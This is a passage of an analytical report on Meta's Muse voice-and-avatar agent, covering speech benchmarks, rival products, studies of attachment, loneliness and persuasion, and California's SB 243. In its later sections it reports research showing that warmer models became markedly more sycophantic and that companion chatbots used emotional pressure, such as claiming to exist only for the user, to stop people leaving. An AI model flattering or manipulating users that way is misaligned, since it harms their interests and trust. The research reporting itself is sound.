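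Recovery after an interruption is harder to score. Full-Duplex-Bench uses a language model to rate the reply's relevance from 0 to 5, and the *D2* model received 4.56. But a relevant reply can still begin with two sentences that the user has already heard, so a high rating wouldn't rule out the repetition that the daily Muse user complained about.

Later versions of the benchmark come closer to real calls. Version 1.5 tests overlapping voices, including when a third person speaks to the user or someone talks in the background. Judging by the titles listed in *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (2026), version 2 tests longer conversations with an automated examiner, and version 3 tests tool use when people hesitate and correct themselves. Version 3 is the most relevant to an agent. If a user says, "Book it for seven, no, eight," the agent has to choose the booking tool and enter the right hour.

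*Context Spanning* (2026) used version 3 of the test to evaluate a full-duplex speech model connected to a separate language model. The test has 100 scenarios and measures whether the system picks the right tool, fills in the right details and completes the task, and how long it takes. The combined system was competitive at using tools, but it handled pauses and interruptions poorly and struggled when one turn depended on earlier ones. Muse may also separate its voice from its agent, so a similar test could show whether it has the same weaknesses.

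Version 2 uses OpenAI's GPT-Realtime as the examiner, which *Instruct-FD* (2026) argues makes results harder to reproduce and limits the test to what the examiner can do. *Instruct-FD* tests whether a system follows instructions about turn-taking. For example, a user who keeps getting cut off could tell Muse to stay quiet until asked for a reply.

*TurnBench* (2026) notes that scores from different tests aren't interchangeable because each benchmark defines interruptions, fillers and backchannels differently. It compared 14 systems under one set of rules. The strongest system detected 84.5% of the ends of turns, with a median delay of 368 milliseconds, and 94.5% of interruptions, with a median delay of 994 milliseconds. A voice agent would normally keep talking over the user until it recognised the interruption, which typically took even this system about a second.

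### Good timing and good answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures several abilities separately, because a model can take turns smoothly and still give poor answers. According to its *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, the company tests conversation with part of Full-Duplex-Bench. It tests reasoning with Big Bench Audio, a set of spoken puzzles. In one type, each person in a chain calls the previous person honest or a liar, and the model has to work out whether the last person is telling the truth.

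A voice model can be good at conversation but poor at reasoning. In the mid-November figures from Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, PersonaPlex, an open full-duplex model, scored 91.0% on conversation and 19.1% on reasoning. StepAudio 3 Realtime had the best scores on both, 98.9% and 99.7%, but took 8.83 seconds to produce its first sound. That is too long for a natural conversation, though hard puzzles may account for part of the delay.

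Basic turn-taking has improved quickly. A preview of Google's speech model from September 2025 scored 30.3% on the conversation test, while Gemini 3.8 Live, released a year later, scored 96.1%. The leading products now differ little on this test. Grok Voice 3.0 scored 97.0%, and the two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 scored 94.9% and 97.3%.

The differences are much larger when a model has to complete a task. *τ-Voice* simulates a caller with a customer service problem and checks whether the voice agent solves it while following the company's rules. It builds on an earlier text benchmark, so researchers can compare an agent's success in speech and in writing. Meta has published no such comparison for Muse.

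OpenAI's results suggest that task success depends heavily on the model behind the voice. GPT-Live-1 solved 74.5% of the τ-Voice cases when GPT-6 Astra did the reasoning at a medium setting, but 59.3% with the cheaper Sol at a low setting. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live similarly solved 30.1% without extended thinking and 68.6% with it, and the thinking delayed its first sound by only 0.17 seconds. So two Muse calls could sound equally fluent but differ greatly in how well the agent does the errand.

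OpenAI's lead on this test is somewhat uncertain because the leaderboard's figures for GPT-Live-1 come from a single trial. Artificial Analysis says that in the later τ-Voice 2.0, GPT-Live also runs under special settings, with extra instructions to pass reasoning and tool use to the second model. The other models receive only the standard instructions.

### Do people prefer the voice that gets things done?

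Artificial Analysis also lets people hold live calls with two models without knowing which is which, then vote for the one they prefer. The tasks include booking a dental appointment and ordering takeaway food. The votes produce an Elo rating, a system best known from chess. On the usual scale, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated model depends on the difference in ratings, d:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

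In Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* of late September, the most popular model was a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, rated 1,046, which completed 74.6% of its tasks. Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 completed 94.7% but was rated 908. Given the 138-point gap, people would be expected to prefer the Gemini model about 69% of the time, although it failed almost five times as often.

Speed may explain part of this. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted in August that the Gemini model started speaking after 0.96 seconds, compared with 1.14 and 1.54 seconds for two less popular models. But Grok Voice 2.0 started after 0.70 seconds on the November leaderboard and was less popular than Gemini, so voters evidently also cared about other things, perhaps the sound of the voice or how the model replied.

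So a user's remark that Muse "feels natural" is poor evidence that it gets bookings right. But a voice agent can both feel natural and get tasks right. By mid-November, Grok Voice 3.0 had a rating of 1,059 and completed 94.8% of its tasks.

In the late September ranking, ElevenLabs' standard cascade of separate programs came fifth out of 21 in popularity and third in task success. The older design can still compete with models that work with sound directly, which is another reason not to infer Muse's quality from its architecture.

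A combined score depends heavily on which tests it includes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced its overall index in June, it gave equal weight to reasoning, conversation and customer service tasks. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 led with 77.2, the average of its scores of 96.6, 95.3 and 39.8. By November its index had dropped to 73.6, although those three scores hadn't changed, because the index now counts the votes and task success from the live calls and leaves out the conversation test. A model that constantly interrupts people therefore loses points only if voters mind or the task fails.

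In October, Riley (2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 from SpaceXSI outscores OpenAI and Google on speech-to-speech index* that Grok Voice 3.0 ranked first on the new index with 86.9. SpaceXSI is the current name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A month later, Phonic 1 led with 87.1, followed by Grok, GPT-Live-1 with Astra at 83.2, and Gemini 3.8 Live with extended thinking at 82.6.

### Where does Muse stand?

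Muse isn't on the leaderboard, and neither are Claude, Copilot or Doubao. Artificial Analysis' ranking of Muse Voice Transcribe covers only transcription. Muse Realtime Voice may be missing because Meta has presented it as part of the Muse app, while most commercial models in these tests are available for developers to connect to other software.

Meta's figure of 870 milliseconds is hard to compare with the delays on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, because Meta measured its own system and hasn't specified the questions or the connection. The leaderboard lists 0.81 seconds for Grok Voice 3.0, 1.18 for Gemini 3.8 Live and 1.34 for GPT-Live-1 with Astra. Muse would look very good next to these, especially since its figure includes the first picture. But how a delay is measured can matter a lot. Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, wrote of response cycles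 under 500 milliseconds for Gemini, less than half the delay that Artificial Analysis measured.

Avatars also need their own test. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* uses 237 clips from real video calls between two people to test 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour. It tests recognising these signals separately from producing them. The models could answer direct questions about what the camera showed but didn't use the video to follow the conversation. For example, a model might correctly answer "Am I frowning?" but not react when the user frowned at its suggestion.

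*VideoFDB* also evaluated systems that first generate speech and then animate a face to match it. It concluded that this design can't produce the signals people exchange while both are active, such as nodding while the other person talks. The benchmark could test Meta's statement that Muse's avatar reacts while it listens, but it doesn't include Muse's calls, which came later.

### How the rivals compare

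OpenAI began replacing the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode on 8 July 2026, US time. Paying users got GPT-Live-1 and free users a somewhat weaker version, according to 雷科技's *GPT-Live实测* (2026). The Chinese outlet judged that ChatGPT had caught up with Doubao and Gemini in voice interaction and surpassed them in some respects. By September, both ChatGPT and Gemini spoke more naturally than before, according to Wankhede's *Gemini Live vs. ChatGPT Voice* (2026).

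ChatGPT and Gemini Live also accept live video from the phone's camera, which Meta hasn't announced for Muse's calls. ChatGPT added it in December 2024, at first for paying users, and Google made camera and screen sharing in Gemini Live free in 2025. A user with a leaking tap can point the phone at it and ask which part to turn. A Muse user would have to describe the tap, even though the call looks like a video call.

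Grok is the rival most like Muse because SpaceXSI has both animated characters and an agent. The characters, called companions, arrived in July 2025. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime-style woman. Riley reports that a separate product, Grok Bot, handles errands such as booking dinner, and that its voice mode uses Grok Voice 3.0. Tesla drivers also use Grok to check calendars and answer email, and they have millions of spoken conversations with it a day.

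SpaceXSI also reports that Grok answers about 20,000 calls a day for the satellite internet service Starlink and resolves roughly 70% of them without a human. A resolved call may only mean that the customer hung up. Still, Meta has released no comparable figure for Muse.

Microsoft's Copilot has had an animated character called Mico, a small, colourful blob that changes expression and shape during voice conversations, since October 2025. Users can turn it off. Microsoft also tested Portraits, a set of stylised human faces, with adults only. Anthropic added a voice mode to Claude's mobile apps in May 2025, with five voices and no face. Paying users could ask it about their email and calendar.

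ByteDance's Doubao is mainly a Chinese product. 智能驾驶局's *AI Native 产品分析系列七* (2026) placed it in the leading group of consumer voice products as of June 2026 and named Seeduplex as its speech model. In 2025, Doubao added video calls that let users show it their surroundings.

In the table, a year in brackets marks older information that may have changed, and a dash means the current position is not established.

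| Product | Animated face | Live camera | Interrupt by voice | Tasks during a call | Voices | Availability | Minimum age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | Yes, customisable | Not announced | Yes | Email, shopping, web errands | Hundreds | US | Not given at release |
| ChatGPT Voice | No (2025) | Yes (2024) | Yes | Can pass tasks to a second model | Nine (2025) | Free and paid | 13 (2025) |
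| Gemini Live | No (2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes | Calendar, notes, maps (2025) | Ten (2024) | Free and paid | 13 (2025) |
| Grok | Companions (2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes | Email, calendar; bookings through Grok Bot | — | Apps and Tesla cars | 13 (2025) |
| Copilot | Mico (2025) | Yes (2025) | Yes (2024) | — | — | Mico first in the US (2025) | 18 for Portraits (2025) |
| Claude | No (2025) | — | — | Email and calendar questions (2025) | Five (2025) | Mobile apps (2025) | 18 (2025) |
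| Doubao | — | Yes (2025) | Yes (2025) | — | — | Mainly China | — |

Muse stands out for combining a customisable face with an agent that has its own computer. It trails rivals in availability, since only US users can place calls, and probably in vision. Its hundreds of voices are a smaller advantage, because most people will settle on one.

### Why do only some companies offer a face?

Meta says the avatar reacts while the user speaks to show that Muse is following the conversation. When the line is silent, a user can't tell whether the system is processing or has lost the connection. A light or sound could solve the same problem, so this doesn't explain the dancing or the cowboy hat. Zuckerberg gave another reason at Connect, where he called talking to Muse fun and cute as well as efficient, according to 智东西.

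Microsoft gave a similar reason for Portraits in 2025, saying some users had told it they would feel more comfortable using voice if they had a face to talk to. But Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI, had argued in an essay that August that companies should build AI for people and avoid making it seem to be a person. Mico is a reasonable compromise, since a blob can show attention without looking human. The human faces of Portraits are harder to reconcile with the essay.

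Musk announced Grok's companions as a feature for paying subscribers. The commercial motive is fairly clear, since people who want to return to a character have a reason to keep paying. Meta has a related interest, because it hopes to earn commissions when users shop through Muse.

OpenAI has been more reserved about giving ChatGPT a personality. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without implying an inner life. She gave a fictional backstory and romantic interests as examples of what to avoid. A named character with expressions and gestures makes it harder to avoid implying an inner life, though Jang's essay wasn't about animated faces, and a face doesn't have to come with a backstory.

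There are also simpler reasons to leave out the face. SpaceXSI sells Grok Voice to businesses for customer support and sales, where callers are often on an ordinary telephone with no screen. Drivers shouldn't be watching a face on a screen either. Two of Meta's own examples for Muse, giving it errands while walking or cooking, also work best when the user is looking at something else.

Speech is expensive even without video. Developers pay $4.80 an hour for Grok Voice 3.0, so a user who talked for an hour a day would cost a developer $144 a month. Artificial Analysis puts Gemini 3.8 Live at $0.84 per hour of input audio, or about $25 a month for the same use. These are prices and test costs for outside developers, so Meta's own costs may be much lower. But a company that offers free calls has to pay for every minute, and an attractive face encourages people to talk for longer.

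## Do a voice and a face make people more attached or more trusting?

People apply social habits, such as saying please and thank you, to machines even when they know nobody is there. Researchers call this idea "computers as social actors". According to *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026), people tend to treat a conversational agent more like another person when it has a body, which can be a robot or an on-screen character. Muse's avatar is a body in this sense.

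Research supports that step fairly well. The concern about products like Muse Voice also depends on three claims that need evidence of their own:

- People who treat an agent socially become attached to it.
- Attachment makes them dependent on the agent or takes the place of other relationships.
- They trust the agent more than its reliability justifies.

One claim can be true without the others. A user could be fond of Muse and still see friends as often as before. Another could approve its orders without reading them, even with no fondness for it.

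A voice also has practical benefits. Most people can speak a 75-word request in 30 seconds but need almost two minutes to type it on a phone. Speech also helps people who can't type easily because of a tremor, poor eyesight or trouble with spelling. These benefits don't require a face, but people understand speech better in a noisy room when they can see the speaker's lips, so an accurately animated avatar might help some users with poor hearing.

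Rehearsal is another plausible benefit, since practising an interview aloud is closer to the real thing than typing answers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 18% had used AI companions to practise social interaction. The survey shows demand for rehearsal, but not that it works. De Freitas, who studies AI companions at Harvard Business School, thinks there is only tentative evidence that they help people in the rest of their lives.

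### Text against voice

The most direct test of voice is a four-week randomised trial. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging one. It also varied whether their conversations were open-ended, impersonal or personal. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot, or about 11 per person a day. The researchers measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

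Neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The researchers assigned the voice at random, but participants chose how much to talk beyond what the study required. Loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more, so this pattern doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were also more dependent on it, but either could have come first.

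The trial is also evidence against an engaging voice doing much harm indirectly within four weeks by tempting people to talk for longer. A randomised comparison includes indirect effects, and the trial found that people with the engaging voice were no worse off on average at the end of the month.

The trial could have missed a small effect. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary from person to person. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes a trial more sensitive, but a harm of 0.05 would probably still go undetected.

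The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (March 2025) reported that voice seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence, at least when they used it little. The revised abstract omits this claim, which is reassuring because the claim favoured OpenAI's voice mode and four of the eleven authors worked at the company.

### Attachment to a warm personality

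The evidence that an AI's personality affects attachment is much better. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues varied how strongly a language model tried to form a relationship with its user. Several of the researchers, including Kirk, work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a second list, v, that makes replies warmer when the program adds it to the model's own numbers, h. They controlled its strength with a multiplier, λ:

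h′ = h + λ·v

The trial used five settings of λ, from −1 to 1. At 1, the model joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of its own, while at −1 it was cold and formal. 2,028 British adults each signed up to talk to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% of them stayed to the end.

The table shows how ratings of the warm versions differed from ratings of the cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

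| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Sees the AI as more of a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Feels understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Feels sad that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Expects to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Relies on the AI | +2.7 |
| Finds the AI helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |

People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more in the twentieth. Their sadness at the end of the week's conversations grew, especially in the final week. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would show this pattern.

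The AI's warmth made no detectable difference to participants' emotional health after a month. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05 either way, so even a modest benefit or harm is unlikely. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The rate didn't differ significantly overall between the warm and cold versions.

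The trial is strong evidence that a friendly personality increases attachment, but it compared warm versions with deliberately cold ones. The difference it found is therefore larger than a company would see if it made an ordinary assistant slightly friendlier. Attachment also peaked at a λ of 0.5 and fell at 1, so people can find an AI too friendly. The median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of 0.28, not far below the peak.

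The trial didn't vary voice or appearance. A voice might strengthen attachment by making the same words sound warmer, but Fang and colleagues compared a neutral voice with an engaging one and found no significant effect on dependence.

Surveys of existing chatbot users also suggest that the product's purpose matters. De Freitas describes research in which users of Replika, an app designed for companionship, felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. ChatGPT users felt less close to it than to any of the people in their lives. But people who want a close relationship with an AI are more likely to install Replika, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference the app caused.

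### Relief from loneliness

Much of the case for more companionable AI depends on it relieving loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and colleagues, found that AI can relieve loneliness for a short time. In one experiment, 1,381 people typed to a chatbot for 15 minutes. All the chatbots used GPT-4, but the researchers instructed one to be a caring companion, one to be a formal assistant and one to help only with simple tasks such as arithmetic.

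Loneliness fell from 36.3 to 27.5 on a 100-point scale among people who chatted with the companion, an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. It fell only from 35.8 to 33.7 with the assistant, and didn't change significantly with the limited chatbot. People felt much more "heard" by the companion, which explained much of its advantage. The conversations were typed, so this kind of relief doesn't require a voice or a face.

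The researchers also ran a week-long version, in which loneliness fell by an average of about 6 points during each daily conversation. The relief didn't build up from day to day, and loneliness also declined over the week in a comparison group that only answered questions. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the comparison group (14%), but the results were similar when the researchers included the dropouts.

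Longer trials with other comparisons are less encouraging. Researchers at the University of British Columbia asked 296 first-semester students to text another student, text a supportive chatbot or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that the chatbot did improve students' mood in the short term and expressed more empathy than the human partners.

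De Freitas points out that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting is a serious objection to comparing the chatbot with a human partner, but it doesn't explain why the chatbot did no better than a journal.

In the largest trial, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might sometimes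 prolong brooding and make people slightly less inclined to go out.

This trial is the best evidence that AI conversation can displace human company, because it has a control group that didn't change its habits. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effects, and they could be small, since a trial with about 6,200 people per group can detect differences as small as 0.05 standard deviations. The instructions may also have affected the results, because someone told to discuss personal matters every day might dwell on problems that would otherwise have passed.

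These results are compatible with the short-term relief De Freitas and colleagues found. A person can feel better after a chat and still be lonelier a month later if the chats replace a few dinners with friends. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that warm versions improved people's mood for a while but not their emotional health over the month.

It is also hard to tell whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. More use of social chatbots predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

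Older people might benefit more than students or working adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. She doesn't mention a comparison group. Without one, attention from staff or the passing of time could also explain the improvement.

### What does a face add?

Few experiments isolate the effect of a face. In *Whale You Go Green?*, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared speaking to animated characters with typing to a chatbot. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to discuss sustainability with a beluga whale, an imitation of the activist Greta Thunberg or the actress Emma Watson, an unnamed woman or a text chatbot, or to have no conversation.

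The conversations lasted at least five minutes. Before and after, participants chose between two versions of each of four products, such as shampoo. Both versions cost the same, but one had less packaging. The table shows how many more low-packaging products people chose the second time. It also shows how each group differed from people who had no conversation, adjusted for starting scores and personal characteristics.

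| Condition | Change, out of four products | Adjusted difference from no conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Greta Thunberg avatar | +1.07 | +0.61 |
| Beluga whale avatar | +1.00 | +0.49 |
| Emma Watson avatar | +0.89 | +0.48 |
| Unnamed woman avatar | +0.94 | +0.40 |
| Text chatbot | +0.62 | 0.00 |
| No conversation | +0.57 | — |

The fairest comparison is between the unnamed woman and the text chatbot, since neither had a famous identity or a special persuasive strategy. The woman led people to choose an average of 0.40 more low-packaging products than the chatbot did, or about two extra products for every five people. The four avatars didn't differ significantly from one another, so the whale was about as effective as the human characters.

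This doesn't show that the face caused the effect, because the avatar groups also heard a voice and spoke aloud. The choices were also hypothetical, and people may find it easier to give up packaging when they aren't buying anything. None of the avatars significantly increased the share of a study bonus that people said they would donate to a climate cause, and only the whale improved general environmental attitudes.

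Two months later, only the whale group still chose significantly more low-packaging products than the control group. But by then half the participants had dropped out, and some had talked to their assigned character again.

Experiments that come closer to isolating the effect of a face have found little benefit. *Future You* (2025) describes a system that lets people talk to an AI version of their older selves by text, voice or animated avatar. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn report that the three versions had similar effects on the main outcomes. But even the text version showed a picture of the older self, so the experiment may be a better test of adding movement than of adding a face.

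*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compared a virtual human with a voice alone. Participants rated the voice higher for both trust (7.5 out of 10, against 7.05 for the virtual human) and effectiveness (8.15 against 7.2). These are simple averages, so the differences could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that a face makes people more trusting.

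A realistic but unconvincing face may reduce the sense of company. *Wait for It* (2026), a paper about how AI agents in virtual reality should fill delays, describes earlier research in which less humanlike avatars gave people a stronger feeling of being with someone. One explanation is that a realistic face leads people to expect more than the agent's behaviour delivers. If the same holds for Muse, its default mascot would give people a stronger sense of company than a lifelike human avatar.

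The claim that a face deepens attachment over weeks is still conjecture. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (November 2026) argues that researchers need to test a face separately from a voice, and presents software that adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI. Researchers could use it to give two groups the same voice for a month and show the avatar to only one group.

### Persuasion without a voice

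AI can persuade people without a voice or a face. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and found that AI systems persuaded people more reliably than professional canvassers and world championship debaters did. The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI limited to human writing speed and message length.

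Speech might therefore make this kind of persuasion weaker, because people take in information more slowly by ear than by reading.

That seems to conflict with the whale experiment, where only the spoken conversations changed people's choices. But Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn kept the chatbot's turns short and had it give most figures only on request, so it couldn't overwhelm people with information. A long written argument and a short conversation with a friendly character may persuade people in different ways, and Muse could combine them by showing text beside the avatar.

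### Does trust outrun reliability?

Testing this claim requires measuring both how much people trust an agent and how often it is right. Kirk and colleagues provide partial evidence. The warm versions of their model increased reliance by 2.7 points, although they were no more capable. On most of 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and other abilities, they scored within 2% to 5% of the original model at the settings used in the trial.

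Warmth also made the model more sycophantic, or more inclined to agree with users or flatter them. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest, though these settings were more extreme than any in the four-week trial. A sycophantic agent is a poor interview coach because it praises weak answers, and a poor shopping assistant if it endorses purchases the user doesn't need.

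This supports a modest version of the claim for personality. For voice, the best evidence is a blind test by Artificial Analysis, in which people preferred a Gemini voice model to a Grok model that completed far more of its tasks. People can apparently like a voice agent that often fails, but they may not rely on it.

In the whale experiment, the avatars changed people's choices, but generally not by seeming more credible. The Thunberg avatar had the largest effect, yet its credibility ratings explained almost none of its advantage over the text chatbot. Asking users whether they trust Muse may therefore not show how much it influences them.

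Misplaced trust matters more with an agent because it acts on its mistakes. In the earlier example of misheard requests, checking cut the share that went wrong from about 9% to 0.9%. If a friendly face leads the user to check only half of the requests, the figure becomes:

0.5 × 0.9% + 0.5 × 9% ≈ 5%

The agent would be just as accurate, but users would miss more than five times as many of its mistakes. No one knows whether a face has this effect. An experiment could test it by having Muse make occasional errors in an order and counting how many users notice them with the avatar on and with it off.

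### How far does this apply to Muse?

Muse mainly carries out tasks, which probably limits attachment. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional subjects relied on the AI 8.6 points more than people who debated government policy, three times the effect of a warm personality. Tasks such as ordering groceries differ from both kinds of conversation, but they are less intimate than the emotional ones.

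In October, before voice calls officially arrived, Chow (2026) reported in *Meta's Muse AI Is Winning Over Older Adults. Privacy Experts Are Worried* that older Americans were using Muse for companionship as well as everyday tasks. Cole found that it would take part in sexual role-play. For people who use Muse in these ways, research on companion chatbots is more relevant than research on assistants.

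A cartoon face probably doesn't protect people from attachment or persuasion, since the whale influenced them about as much as the human avatars did. Cuteness might even increase the risk. De Freitas argues that people can feel responsible for an AI that seems to need them, as they do for a pet. He cites an audit of five companion platforms, all of which used emotional pressure when people tried to leave. For example, one companion claimed to exist only for its user. These tactics kept people talking longer.

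Meta's announcement doesn't describe anything like this in Muse. But an avatar that reacts to the conversation could look sad when the user says goodbye, even if Meta didn't intend it to discourage people from hanging up. Meta could avoid this by having the avatar end every call cheerfully.

Muse's memory may matter less for attachment than one would expect. Kirk and colleagues gave half their participants an AI that remembered earlier conversations, and this had little effect on most outcomes. It raised participants' ratings of the AI as a friend by only 3 points on the 100-point scale. However, their AI remembered a month of short chats, while Krištopaitytė (2026) warned in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* that Muse may keep details of a user's friends, relatives and other contacts. A user could come to depend on such a record without feeling any affection for Muse,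 because moving it to another agent would be tedious.

The experiments also involved much less conversation than some people have with Muse. Kirk and colleagues studied sessions of 5 to 10 minutes, while at least one early Muse user has talked to it for more than an hour at a time. The effects may not grow in proportion to use, particularly as people tired of the warm versions over the month. But null results from short daily sessions are only weak evidence that the heaviest users are unaffected.

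People who become attached to Muse may be upset when it changes. De Freitas cites research showing that some users wrote about the change as a loss when Replika removed erotic role-play and when OpenAI switched from GPT-4 to GPT-5. In a separate survey, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, though less than a pet. Meta will presumably keep updating Muse's voice and avatar models, and a new version could make a familiar character sound or move differently.

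The whale experiment is especially relevant because Muse can buy things. A short spoken conversation with a character changed which products people picked, and Meta expects to earn a commission when Muse users shop. Muse may not influence real purchases as much, because participants in the experiment chose among equally priced products and paid nothing. Meta already has the sales data to test this by comparing what people buy after voice-only calls, calls with the avatar and written requests.

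## Which rules apply, and what is Meta's record?

Muse had reached Japan and Singapore by mid-November, according to TechRadar's *Is Mark Zuckerberg's cute new AI assistant a surveillance trap?*, but Meta has announced voice calls only for the United States, so US law matters most for the calls. California's companion chatbot law is the best test for Muse because its coverage depends more on what a chatbot can do than on how its maker advertises it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, eight months before Muse came out.

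### Is Muse a companion chatbot in California?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives "adaptive, human-like responses", and that can meet a user's social needs, including by showing humanlike features and sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

Muse clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain because the law doesn't define "social needs", but Muse has the features the law lists, including a customisable character and a memory. Some older Americans were using Muse for companionship before Meta added voice calls.

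Meta's best defence would be an exclusion for bots "used only for" purposes including customer service, technical assistance, and "productivity and analysis related to source information". Meta presents Muse as a productivity assistant, but the word "only" weakens this defence, because people also use Muse for companionship and sexual role-play, and Meta promotes Muse's dancing avatars.

Meta could reply that every user has a separate agent, so an agent that only pays bills is exempt. That reading seems unlikely. The duties would vary by user, and Meta would have to monitor how each person used Muse and apply the law once a conversation became personal.

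The other two exclusions don't help Meta much. One covers video game characters that can discuss only the game. The other covers stand-alone devices that work as a speaker and voice assistant, but only if they don't sustain a relationship or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. The Muse app isn't a stand-alone device. The Muse Charm may be one, but it gives access to the same agent with the same memory.

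Before Newsom signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned that its definition of a companion chatbot might cover virtual assistants. Another firm, Bass, Berry & Sims, concluded that a chatbot outside the law's exclusions can be covered whatever its purpose. It also reads the law as exempting "transactional or utility-focused bots", and Meta would want to argue that Muse is one. A court might agree, to avoid treating every assistant with a memory as a companion. But Muse probably does count as a companion because of its name, memory and personality, and the voice and face strengthen that case.

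### What SB 243 would require of Meta

Meta would have to give clear notice that Muse is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Someone who opens the Muse app and calls a furry mascot is unlikely to make that mistake. The duty matters more for a lifelike avatar, or when a relative joins a voice-only call halfway through. It might also apply when Muse phones a restaurant, because this clause covers any "person interacting with" the chatbot. But most of the law's other duties concern users, so a court could reject that reading.

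For all users, Meta would need a procedure to prevent Muse from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The procedure would have to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Meta would also have to publish the details on its website.

This duty is harder to carry out in a spoken conversation. A user who says "I can't do this any more" may be frustrated with a spreadsheet or thinking about suicide, and only the tone may show which. A user who is out walking could also easily miss a referral that appears only on the screen. SB 243 doesn't specify whether a referral must be written or spoken, so Meta would do best to provide both during a call.

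The strictest duties apply only when the company knows that a user is a minor. It must tell the minor that the chatbot is AI and, in a continuing conversation, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. This last rule is narrow, since a sexual story might not directly tell the minor to do anything.

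Muse's terms require users to be at least 18, according to 林 (2026), in *Muse成人對話引爭議，Meta區分私密聊天與社群推廣*. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) reported the same limit at launch. Meta can therefore argue that it doesn't knowingly serve minors. If a 15-year-old lies about her age, the special duties begin only when Meta knows her real age. But if Meta has linked her Muse account to an Instagram account for teenagers, a lawyer could argue that Meta already knows.

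Companies must also warn users that companion chatbots may be unsuitable for some minors. From 1 July 2027, they must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services and what procedures they have for responding to suicidal thoughts. California's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data. If Muse counts as a companion chatbot, outsiders could compare Meta's referral numbers with those of other companies, although a high number could mean that more users are in distress or that the system detects distress better.

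Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, legal fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If Meta's failure to provide a referral injured 10,000 people once each, the minimum damages would be $10 million. Meta made that much revenue about every 20 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The company would probably worry more about the publicity and the cost of defending many separate lawsuits.

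### New York's narrower definition

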